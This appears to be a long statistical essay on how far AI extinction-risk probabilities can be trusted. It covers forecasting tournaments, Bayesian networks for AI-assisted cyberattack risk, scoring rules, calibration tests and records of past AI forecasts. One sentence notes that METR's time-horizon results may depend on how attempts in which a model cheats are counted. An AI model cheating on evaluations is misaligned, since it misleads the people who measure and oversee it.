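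A forecaster who has no past cases or theory to rely on has to ask people to trust her judgement. In a months-long Forecasting Research Institute tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability to extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The expert at the 75th percentile and the superforecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100. Participants could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't settle who is right, because that skill may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

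Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters can overestimate the probability of rare events without anyone noticing. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they are scored by squared error, it would take about a trillion questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

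The calculation is correct, but the comparison is very inefficient. Only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event, and luck with the other questions hides the difference. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if all the questions also concerned events with probabilities below 1%. Researchers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating the probability of rare events, but they could not show that a forecaster who does well on 800 questions about rare storms and bank failures will also do well on extinction from AI. This is the reference class problem again, and most of the argument depends on it.

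A new introduction to the essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), maintains that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. Its two authors say they don't object to numerical forecasts in general, and one of them, Narayanan, advises FRI's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable. They mainly want policymakers to recognize that these estimates, unlike most forecasts policymakers receive, do not come from a validated model or method.

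### Deciding without a number

A Bayesian will reply that a policymaker who ignores every probability still has to act. Suppose a safety measure costs $400 billion and would halve the probability p of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. If a government values each life at $1 million, the catastrophe would cost $800 trillion, and the measure is worth buying when

0.5 × p × $800 trillion > $400 billion,

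which means when p is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these values and rejects the measure is acting as if p were below 0.1%, even if nobody has written that down. Savage proved a general result of this kind. Anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency chooses as if she had definite probabilities and maximized expected value. Withholding the number is therefore not neutral. The government has still made a judgement about the risk, but its critics can no longer see what it was.

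This is a good reason to state a probability, but it doesn't make the probability accurate. We can also infer very little about the government's beliefs from its choice, since any p below 0.1% would explain it. The threshold itself depends on other guesses. If the measure reduced the risk by a hundredth instead of a half, it would be worth buying only when p was above 5%.

A government may also have reasons not to maximize expected value. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also compare maximizing expected value to Pascal's wager, because if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a minute probability of it outweighs everything else. This second objection is about the value someone gives to extinction. In the example above, the loss is finite, so a small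 enough p rules out the measure.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the uncertainty applies to their own position too. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. This claim also concerns an event without precedent, and they have no reference class, validated model or track record for it either. They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether such policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

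In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they leave aside the ways in which forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is a reasonable political principle, but it provides no evidence about the risk, and a government that follows it may still make the more dangerous choice.

A second reader pointed out that, for both sides, a single published figure does not show how much a policy would change the probability of catastrophe, which is what a decision depends on. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 1% if governments impose strict safeguards and 6% if they don't, and she expects them to do so with probability 0.8. Her overall forecast is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%. That figure is low only because she expects safeguards, so it isn't evidence that they are unnecessary. FRI's experts may well have reasoned like this. Some of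 them expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules, and the median expert gave a 50% probability that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Forecasters should therefore be asked for the 1% and the 6% separately. Such conditional questions are harder to check, since only one of the two conditions ever occurs. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

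### Building an estimate from parts

A forecaster can make her estimate easier to criticize by splitting the event into parts and giving each a probability. She then has to combine the probabilities without treating related parts as independent. A Bayesian network does this with a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables with arrows to it.

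For example, suppose a cyberattack has two steps, and the attacker succeeds at each with probability 0.8 if the AI model helping him is highly capable and 0.2 if it isn't. The forecaster gives a 0.3 probability to the model being highly capable. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.38, and multiplying the two would give 0.14 for the whole attack. The correct answer is 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2², or 0.22, because a model that helps with the first step will probably help with the second. If the forecaster learns that the first step succeeded, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of a highly capable model to 0.63 and the probability of success at the second step to 0.58.

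Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built networks of this kind for nine types of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. Each multiplies four factors to get an expected annual loss in dollars:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each necessary step of the attack. An expert estimates each probability assuming that the attacker has completed the previous step.

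Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, using threat reports, police and government statistics and case studies. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To estimate how the factors change as AI improves, they measured capability with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated each factor assuming that AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

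Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts gave estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. That model alone required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts.

Each human expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each answer. A computer then repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculated the loss. Each calculation used only one expert's distributions, so the answers of someone who is pessimistic about everything stayed together. This produced a distribution for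 the expected annual loss, and Murray and colleagues report its mean and the range that contains its middle half.

The best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. The simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which removed some of the very large losses that had raised the baseline average.

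On the one model that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. Small disagreements grow when factors are multiplied. If one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half as large as the other's, its expected loss is an eighth as large. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

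The ranges express the experts' beliefs and aren't guaranteed to contain the truth at any stated rate. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts. This tests only consistency, since all nine could be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and say they published them so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, a purpose the models serve well.

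*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for deciding when an AI model's risk becomes intolerable, using phishing as its example. It suggests treating an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations, as with the Beta priors on a model's success rate. If an expert puts an attack's success rate at 10%, with a weight of 20 observations, and investigators then record 4 successes in 10 real attacks, the estimate rises to 20%.

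Jackson and colleagues say that such networks can model the risk of a catastrophe without a history of catastrophes. That is true, but the estimate then consists almost entirely of expert opinion, and they acknowledge that there may be too little data for a meaningful result. The most demanding of the checks they propose, which an error statistician would also ask for, is whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted later incidents, such as the 2025 espionage campaign in which AI carried out most of the operations.

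Even a network that passed this test would be hard to extend to the probability of extinction. Cybercrime already happens, so forecasters can start from a baseline and estimate how much AI raises or lowers it. Murray and colleagues note that a kind of attack that has never occurred has a baseline of zero attackers and zero attempts, so forecasters have to choose absolute values instead of estimating an increase. They say their approach does not work at all for entirely new threats.

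### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose someone nevertheless constructs a careful model and concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of particle colliders as their main example, why nobody should adopt that figure without a correction. The model gives the probability of the catastrophe X if the argument A behind it is sound. The probability a decision-maker needs is

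P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the second term is 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the original estimate.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Probability if it is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
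| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 900 |
| 30% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

Refining the model so that its estimate falls from one in a million to one in a billion leaves the overall probability almost unchanged, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve it. Similarly, additional trials helped little when the evaluator doubted her elicitation. A second argument would help much more if it were independent of the first, which requires that the two share no assumptions. If the second argument also had a 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the overall probability would fall to about 2 in a million.

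The correction raises small estimates and can lower large ones. In the last row, a forecaster whose argument gives a probability of 30%, and who would otherwise believe 5%, should lower her estimate to 25%. The correction is therefore not biased toward optimism or pessimism, although it makes a claim that the risk is one in a million hard to defend.

Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the same point, and infer that a forecaster who follows it must always guess, since no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. This goes too far for familiar kinds of argument, because people can count how often similar ones have failed. There are no such failures to count for arguments about superintelligent AI, so the probability that such an argument is flawed is a guess. The probability of catastrophe if it is flawed has even less support. Nearly all of the answer in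 the first two rows of the table comes from these two guesses.

### What tests can establish

An error statistician would not assign a probability to the catastrophe, and she could learn very little from the record without one. AI chatbots have been widely used for four years with no catastrophe on FRI's scale. If the chance of one were the same each year and independent of other years, the calculation used for the 100 failed hacking attempts would give a 95% upper limit of 53% a year. Reducing that limit to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the AI systems would not stay the same for even one year.

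She can, however, test claims that the argument for catastrophe depends on. One such claim is that AI makes moderately skilled attackers more successful. Researchers can test it by randomly giving some attackers access to AI in a controlled exercise, as Hong and colleagues did with novices in biology. Murray and colleagues would prefer such data to expert opinion. But they point out that these trials are expensive and sometimes infeasible, since a state's best spies will not volunteer, and cannot measure AI systems that do not exist yet.

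Forecasts could also be tested on smaller disasters. In the FRI survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 62% probability to AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event before the end of 2050, with half of that probability falling by 2035. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger losses from losses of this size. That requires a stable relationship between the frequencies of small and large AI disasters, as there is for asteroids, and nobody has shown that one exists. Even the forecast for small disasters would be hard to refute. It implies a 69% chance of no such disaster by 2035, so the absence of one by then would be only weak evidence against it.

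Her report would list which claims have passed a severe test and which haven't. For AI-enabled attacks on power grids, it might read: "In a randomized trial, AI doubled the success rate of moderately skilled attackers on a copy of a small utility's network. Nobody has tested attacks on large utilities, attacks on many utilities at once, or how quickly operators could restore power." This is more informative than a bare 2% because a government can use it to decide which experiment to fund next.

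The drawback is that the report gives the government no way to weigh the measure's $400 billion price against the risk, or to compare the risk from AI with the risk from pandemics, so it doesn't settle whether to spend the money now. Waiting for a severe test of the whole argument is also a decision, and if the pessimists are right, the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe. Someone who has to act before then will need a probability, or at least a range of probabilities, which is in effect a set of priors.

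A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. The median expert puts the probability of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Both figures are well above the 0.1% threshold, so a government that believes the measure would halve the risk can buy it without deciding which figure is right. If the measure cost $12 trillion, the threshold would be 3%, and the decision would depend on how fast AI is progressing. Evaluators can measure that progress, and the government could commit in advance to acting if it passed a stated point.

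## Checking forecasts against outcomes

A government that plans to act on forecasts needs to know how good the forecasters are. It can't learn much from a single outcome. But if a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, anyone can check whether about 70% of them happened, as they should.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. For example, a forecaster who knows that 60% of the events in a series happen can say 60% every time. These forecasts lack sharpness, which is how close forecasts come to 0% or 100%.

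Suppose three people forecast the same ten events. Four of the first five events happen, and two of the last five.

| Forecaster | Probability for each of the first five | Probability for each of the last five | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 80% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Carl | 100% | 20% | 0.24 | infinite |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic penalty is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower values are better on both measures.

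Ana and Ben are both calibrated, but Ben scores better because he distinguishes the likelier events from the others. Carl distinguishes them equally well and then exaggerates. If a forecaster gives the same probability p to a group of events, and a share f of them happens, the average squared penalty for the group is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first part measures poor calibration. It is zero for Ana and Ben and 0.04 for Carl in both groups, which cancels his advantage over Ana. His logarithmic penalty is infinite because he was certain of an event that didn't happen. The logarithmic score is better suited to rare disasters. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same squared penalty, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2.

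Both scores are proper, the property on which the accuracy argument for probability relied. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports r, her expected squared penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the (r − q)² term in the expected penalty depends on the forecaster's report, r, and it is smallest when r equals q, the probability she believes. If she believes 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%, the same as for reporting 50%.

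A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. In a contest with one large prize, exaggerating may give her the best chance of coming first. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere adds that scoring rules often discourage forecasters from sharing information, and suggests scoring forecasters in teams.

### A forecaster who says 90%

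Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 90% to each of 20 events, and 15 happen. If she is calibrated and the events are independent, the probability that 15 or fewer happen is 0.043. An error statistician would therefore reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that she is calibrated. The result is good evidence that she is overconfident, since the claim that her true hit rate is below 90% has a severity of 0.96. The evidence that she is badly overconfident is much weaker, since the claim that her true hit rate is below 80% has a severity of only 0.63.

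With a uniform prior on the hit rate, 15 hits in 20 forecasts give a Bayesian the posterior Beta(16, 6). Its mean is 73%, its 95% credible interval runs from 53% to 89%, and the probability that the rate is below 90% is 0.99. A Bayesian who already trusted the forecaster might use a Beta(18, 2) prior, which is equivalent to 18 hits in 20 earlier forecasts, and would get a posterior mean of 82.5%. Another might give a 50% probability to perfect calibration, meaning a hit rate of exactly 90%, and spread the rest evenly over all hit rates. Fifteen hits have a probability of 0.032 if the forecaster is calibrated and 0.048 under the even spread, so the Bayes factor against calibration is only 1.5 and the probability of calibration would fall only from 50% to 40%.

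All these calculations assume that the events are independent, which is doubtful when the questions are about AI, because next year's benchmark scores, revenues and time horizons all depend on how fast AI progresses. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a normal year, in which each of the 20 events happens with probability 0.95, and a 20% chance of a slow year, in which each happens with probability 0.70. Her forecast of 90% is then exactly right for every event, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. But the chance that 15 or fewer happen is 0.3% in a normal year and 76% in a slow one. Overall it is 15%, so her result is no longer significant.

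In this example, 20 questions contain about as much information on her hit rate as six independent ones. A thousand questions about the same year would contain only about as much as nine. She can't tell from one year's outcomes how strongly they depend on a shared pace, so she needs questions from several years.

### How AI forecasts have done

The tournament in which experts gave a 3% probability to extinction from AI also asked questions with nearer deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, who made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual outcomes of four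 AI questions.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four occurring would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', a Bayes factor of 65 in the experts' favour. But better language models contributed to all four outcomes. If a gold-level result had guaranteed the other three, the factor would be less than 4.

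The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Sempere warns that predicting no change does well only until a change occurs. If a pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring each year, there is an 82% chance of a decade without one, after which a forecaster who always said 0% will have a better score than one who correctly said 2%.

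FRI also found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the record gives no reason to prefer the pessimists or the optimists about extinction. But this is only weak evidence that short-term skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the actual outcomes at the end of 2025. Most of the participants were recruited through an AI newsletter and social media.

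| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a strong reference solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
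| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Outcomes should exceed calibrated medians about half the time. Here, five of the seven did. If the questions were independent, calibrated medians would be exceeded five or more times in seven with 23% probability, so there is no clear sign of bias in either direction. However, this test ignores the size of the errors, and revenue was nearly double the forecast.

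The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. But if the forecasts were calibrated and the events independent, all three events would happen 12% of the time, so the poor score may just be bad luck.

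In November and December 2025, FRI's current expert panel also forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. The forecast was clearly too low. But as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and the median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.2's score is 15% to 58%.

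In April and May 2026, FRI asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project grades its own scenario and estimates that quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it had predicted in April of that year. It expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

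The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern measures of computing power, and most of those measures grew roughly on schedule. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on their published graph, which contained an error. A scenario describes one path without probabilities, so no proper score applies to it. Some of this scenario's claims are also vague, which makes them hard to prove wrong. One reader complained that the forecasters never defined "frequently" when they wrote about companies updating their models.

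Cotra, the METR researcher, decided within weeks that one of her forecasts was too low. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the forecast felt much too conservative, and raised her guess to over 100 hours. This is her revised judgement and not yet an observed error, because the question does not resolve until 31 December 2026. The result may also depend on how METR counts attempts in which a model cheats. Her forecasts for 2025, which she reviews on Planned Obsolescence, were mostly too high on benchmarks but too low on AI revenue, which she expected to be $17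 billion and which reached about $30.5 billion.

Cotra also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, such as organizing a child's birthday party, and five that it probably would not, such as organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She expected to be right about four in each list. Faster progress than she expects would raise her score on the first list and lower it on the second, so the two effects partly cancel in the total. A forecaster who always underestimates AI could therefore look calibrated on the total, so it is better to score the two lists separately.

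Comparing forecasters with each other is just as hard. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from a 6-point lead for the bots to a 6.5-point lead for the professionals. That interval is too wide to show that they are equally good, but it does exclude a lead as large as the 20 points the professionals had in the second quarter of 2025.

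Prediction markets provide much larger samples. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts on four platforms and found that the market probabilities were highly calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. An average over all the contracts can hide such bias.

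An individual forecaster of AI progress would need years to build a useful record. A test with 80% power at the 5% significance level would need about 70 independent questions to distinguish a true hit rate of 80% from the 90% she claims. If the outcomes each year depended on a shared pace, as in the earlier example, she would need more than 200 questions, or about 11 years at 20 a year. Existing results can reveal a large error on a particular question, such as AI revenue in 2025, but they can't show whether someone's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time.

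### Positions that combine the two accounts

A forecaster who states degrees of belief and then compares them with frequencies uses both approaches. Several statisticians have defended combining them in some way.

In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. The theorem does not require independent events, because each forecast takes the earlier outcomes into account. It therefore applies even when outcomes depend on a shared pace, as long as each question resolves before the next forecast is made. It does not apply when someone makes 20 forecasts in January that all resolve in December.

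Dawid uses Bayesian degrees of belief but checks them against observed frequencies, as error statisticians do. The result is awkward for Bayesians because a forecaster who is certain of being calibrated can't use Bayes' theorem to work out how to respond to lasting miscalibration, which she gave a probability of zero. A strict Bayesian can reply that every record is finite, and that no finite run of misses contradicts her beliefs. For Mayo, calibration measures long-run performance, and good average performance does not show that any single claim has passed a severe test.

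George Box, in 1980, gave each approach a separate job. A Bayesian model assigns a joint probability to the data and the unknown quantity θ, which splits into two factors:

P(data, θ | model) = P(θ | data, model) × P(data | model).

Box used the first factor, the posterior, to estimate θ, and the second in a significance test of the model, including its prior. In 1984, Donald Rubin proposed a related check, now called a posterior predictive check, which compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model.

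Suppose the 20 forecasts at 90% came from four years, five in each, and all five misses fell in the same year. The Bayesian draws a hit rate from his Beta(16, 6) posterior, simulates 20 independent outcomes at that rate, and records the largest number of misses in any year. He repeats this many times. A year with five misses appears in about 1.5% of the simulations, so he should suspect that the events were not independent and let the hit rate in his model vary from year to year.

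Strict Bayesians object that the check uses the same data twice and depends on results that never occurred, contrary to the likelihood principle. They would rather compare the model with an explicit alternative. Error statisticians worry instead that the check is too lenient because the model has already adapted to the data. The simulation did reveal the fault, but a test that takes the five misses as given supports their worry here, because it puts the probability that all five fall in one year at only 0.03%.

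Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi made such checks central to their account of Bayesian statistics in 2013. They reject the idea that science advances by raising the posterior probability of the true model, because usually every model being considered is false. They test the prior along with the model's other assumptions, and learn most when a failed check forces them to build a better model. They use Bayesian methods to fit models but share Mayo's emphasis on trying to refute those models. Mayo welcomed this in a published comment but argued that the checks need an error-statistical justification. A strict Bayesian will object that without probabilities for models, Gelman and Shalizi have no principled way to average the forecasts of several curves that all fit the data, as in the time-horizon example.

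The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt defended frequentist methods in essays from 2012 and 2014 because many of them offer worst-case guarantees, while Bayesian methods do well on average if the prior is right. He would use whichever suits the problem. One of his examples is online learning, where a program is guaranteed to predict almost as well as the best predictor in a given set, whatever the outcomes are.

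Bayesian averaging guarantees that a forecaster's total logarithmic penalty will not greatly exceed the best expert's, whatever the outcomes. If she starts with equal weights on ten experts and updates them by Bayes' theorem after each outcome, her average gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least a tenth of the probability that the best expert gave it. Her total penalty exceeds his by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, which is 0.023 per question over 100 questions. The guarantee requires no assumption about independence, but her forecasts will still underestimate AI progress if all ten experts underestimate it. Strict Bayesians object that preparing for the worst sequence wastes what a person knows about the likely ones. Mayo's objection to relying on performance also applies, since a low total penalty does not show which of the experts' claims are well tested.

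Cella and Martin want a measure of belief with guaranteed error rates. They start with the relative likelihood of a hit rate, which is the probability of the observed result under that rate divided by its highest probability under any rate. The plausibility of a rate is a p-value, calculated as the probability, if that rate is true, of a result that gives it a relative likelihood no higher than the observed one. A claim is as plausible as the most plausible rate it allows, and its support is 1 minus the plausibility of its negation.

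With 15 hits out of 20, "the hit rate is 90% or more" has a plausibility of 0.17, so "below 90%" has a support of 0.83. This is lower than the severity of 0.96 because the plausibility also includes the probability of a perfect score, which fits rates near 90% even less well than 15 hits do. If a claim is false, the true rate satisfies its negation, and the p-value of the true rate is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. A false claim therefore gets a support of 0.95 or more at most 5% of the time.

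Posterior probabilities lack this guarantee. Cella and Martin cite the "false confidence theorem", which shows that there are always false claims to which a posterior tends to give high probability. For example, suppose the true hit rate is exactly 90% and 18 of 20 events happen. A uniform prior then gives a 98.8% probability that the rate differs from 90% by more than 0.1 percentage points, while the support for that claim is zero. A Bayesian can fairly answer that such a narrow range was always unlikely to contain the rate, and that 98.8% is a sensible probability to use when betting on the claim.

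Strict Bayesians also object that support and plausibility depend on results that never occurred. Cella and Martin argue that frequentist statistics has no adequate language for support, but Mayo could reply that severity already measures it with one number. Support and plausibility are less convenient than a posterior for someone deciding whether to rely on the forecaster, because they don't provide a single probability from which to calculate an expected loss. The claim that the hit rate is at least 90% has a support of 0 and a plausibility of 0.17, but Cella and Martin warn against reading such numbers as bounds on a true probability.
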